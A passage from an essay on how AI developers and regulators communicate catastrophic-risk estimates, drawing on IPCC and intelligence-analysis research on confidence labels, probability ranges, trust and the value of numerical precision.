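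This result is encouraging for anyone who writes for officials, but the participants worked with three separate descriptions, so it does not show that they would have understood a single label such as "medium confidence". In the release example, the three descriptions might be that the evidence on test recognition is poor, that credible estimates run from 0.02 to 0.5 percent, and that more runs of the same tests would not change those estimates. The board could learn from the third description, but not from "medium", that delaying the release to repeat the tests would be pointless.

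In a case from 2007, a decision-maker kept the two ideas apart. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. By Hayden's account, he was sure the site was part of a weapons programme, but he gave this judgment only "low confidence" because analysts had not found the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and decided against one. Low confidence favoured restraint because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to act. For an AI release, the effect of low confidence would also depend on who bears that burden.

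IPCC authors are less consistent. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment and its special reports. Between 210 and 247 experts answered each question about assigning confidence levels. They raised their confidence when evidence and agreement improved, as the guidance intends, but gave somewhat more weight to evidence than to agreement. Under the guidance, authors should assign no confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12 percent of the experts declined to assign one in that case.

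Kause and colleagues also asked the experts what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" at two levels of confidence. With high confidence, 50 percent of the ranges for "likely" and 42 percent of those for "very unlikely" were inside the official band. With medium confidence, the shares fell to 18 and 20 percent, the ranges were about 3 percentage points wider on average, and their endpoints were closer to 50 percent.

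These low scores exaggerate the misunderstanding. The researchers counted a range as accurate only if all of it was inside the official band, so an expert who widened the range because confidence was lower could be marked wrong. Widening is a reasonable response under the nested-set model, but the guidance doesn't specify how much to widen, so the experts had to guess.

For a small risk, a shift towards 50 percent means a higher estimate. If readers treated "exceptionally unlikely (medium confidence)" the same way, the confidence label would raise their probability estimate as well as describing the evidence. Kause and colleagues did not test that term. But a shift of even one percentage point would be ten times the company's threshold, so the company could not safely leave the adjustment to readers.

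American intelligence analysts and their readers are similarly unsure what a confidence level adds to a probability estimate, because the same factors matter equally for both, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024). The uncertainty is greater because agencies define confidence levels differently.

Even when a confidence label is well defined, readers can struggle to tell which claim it applies to. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives the example of an IPCC sentence about tipping points, which are thresholds for abrupt and irreversible change. The sentence states that the exact thresholds remain uncertain and that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, then ends with "medium confidence". It is unclear whether the label covers both claims. A developer could create the same ambiguity by writing "the system has limited capabilities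 and our safeguards are effective (medium confidence)". Developers should give each claim its own sentence and grade.

### Which values readers expect within a range

A range leaves readers to decide which values inside it are most probable. Teigen reports that people often treat every outcome in a range as equally likely, even when the underlying distribution peaks in the middle. They also judge a forecast correct if the outcome falls anywhere in the range, even at its edge, and much less correct if it falls just outside.

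Suppose the board reads "between 0.02 and 0.5 percent per year" in this way. The middle of the range is 0.26 percent, 2.6 times the 0.1 percent threshold. Only a sixth of the range is below the threshold, so the board might conclude that the safety claim has a one-in-six chance of being true. With equal weights on the three models, the chance was two in three. The range supports neither figure, because it doesn't specify how probable the values inside it are. Printing all three estimates would at least show the board that two of them are near the bottom of the range.

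Readers also infer more from a single bound than it states. People who hear that temperatures will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees" tend to expect a rise not far above that, because a speaker who expected a much larger rise would have named a higher figure. By the same reasoning, "below 0.5 percent" suggests a risk just under 0.5 percent. If a company publishes only its upper bound, readers could therefore mistake model C's estimate for the company's best guess. Teigen also cites a study in which people trusted climate projections less when they gave only the worst case than when they gave the full range.

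People are poor at connecting the width of a range with confidence. Software developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 50, 75 or 90 percent confidence, although higher confidence requires a wider range. Less numerate readers tend to associate narrow ranges with high probabilities.

Reports based on nested sets pose a serious difficulty for readers who associate precision with certainty. In the release example, the company would have medium confidence in "0.02 to 0.08 percent" and high confidence in "0.02 to 0.5 percent", but these readers would expect the narrower range to have the higher grade. A regulator that requires both ranges should also require a sentence explaining that the second is wider because it includes a model that the first leaves out. The regulator should also check that a company's experts widened their ranges for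 the higher grade.

### Ranges and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as developers may fear. In one experiment, participants read a news article about a fall in British unemployment. Some saw only the estimate of 116,000, while others also saw a numerical range around it or a verbal statement of uncertainty. Across the experiments, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

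The result favours publishing ranges, but it may not apply to AI companies, which have much more to gain from a low risk estimate than a statistics office has from a particular unemployment figure. Readers may take a company's wide range as a sign of honesty or as an excuse. A wide range could also reduce trust for good reason. In the release example, the top of the range is 25 times the bottom, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the company doesn't know whether its system is safe.

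A precise figure can make readers more or less trusting, depending on the question and the setting. In an early study by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. When asked which statement made them more sceptical, they also chose the precise one. In weather forecasting, where people expect uncertainty, they trusted single figures less than ranges. A company that submitted "0.00093", a figure that comes from an arbitrary choice of average, might therefore look expert to one official and suspicious to another.

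### The value of extra precision

Precise numbers are worth printing if the extra digits contain information. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts from a tournament to coarser categories, including ones that match the terms American intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

The Brier score can measure the accuracy lost when a word replaces a numerical probability. If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster reports r instead, the expected penalty rises by (p − r)². Suppose a good forecaster's estimate is 78 percent and an editor replaces it with "likely", which on the American scale runs from 55 to 80 percent. If a reader takes the midpoint, 67.5 percent, the expected penalty rises by about 0.011, which is small for one question but adds up over thousands.

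For rare harms, the loss is very small by this measure. If model B is right, the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.0008. A reader who sees "exceptionally unlikely" and takes the midpoint of the IPCC's band assumes a probability of 0.005. The expected penalty rises by only 0.000018, about 600 times less than in the first case, although the reader now thinks the risk is five times the threshold instead of just below it. Rounding small probabilities could therefore appear almost harmless in a tournament scored this way, even though it could easily reverse a decision about a catastrophe.

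A board that took the probability to be 0.005 would choose limited release. That is also the best choice under models B and C, so the company loses nothing by rounding if either is right. If model A is right, full release would have been worth 0.8 of a year's benefit and limited release only 0.58, so the company loses 0.22 by rounding. To avoid that loss, the board would need evidence for model A, which more decimal places in the team's estimate would not provide.

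The tournament result therefore does not carry over directly to catastrophic AI risks. Its questions were later resolved, so researchers could check whether the difference between 70 and 78 percent was informative, but there is no record of past catastrophes for checking the difference between 0.0002 and 0.0008. The result does apply to the parts of a safety case that rest on events people can count, such as attempts to get past safeguards. On the IPCC's scale, attempts that succeed 3 percent of the time and 8 percent of the time are both "very unlikely" to succeed, yet over 10,000 attempts those rates produce 300 and 800 breaches.

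Analysts can learn to publish numbers even if they dislike them at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, tried adding a score out of ten to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members initially objected that numbers would make their judgments look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice. The head of the unit reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments. AI assessors could do the same but would need a finer scale, because every estimate in the release example rounds to 0/10.
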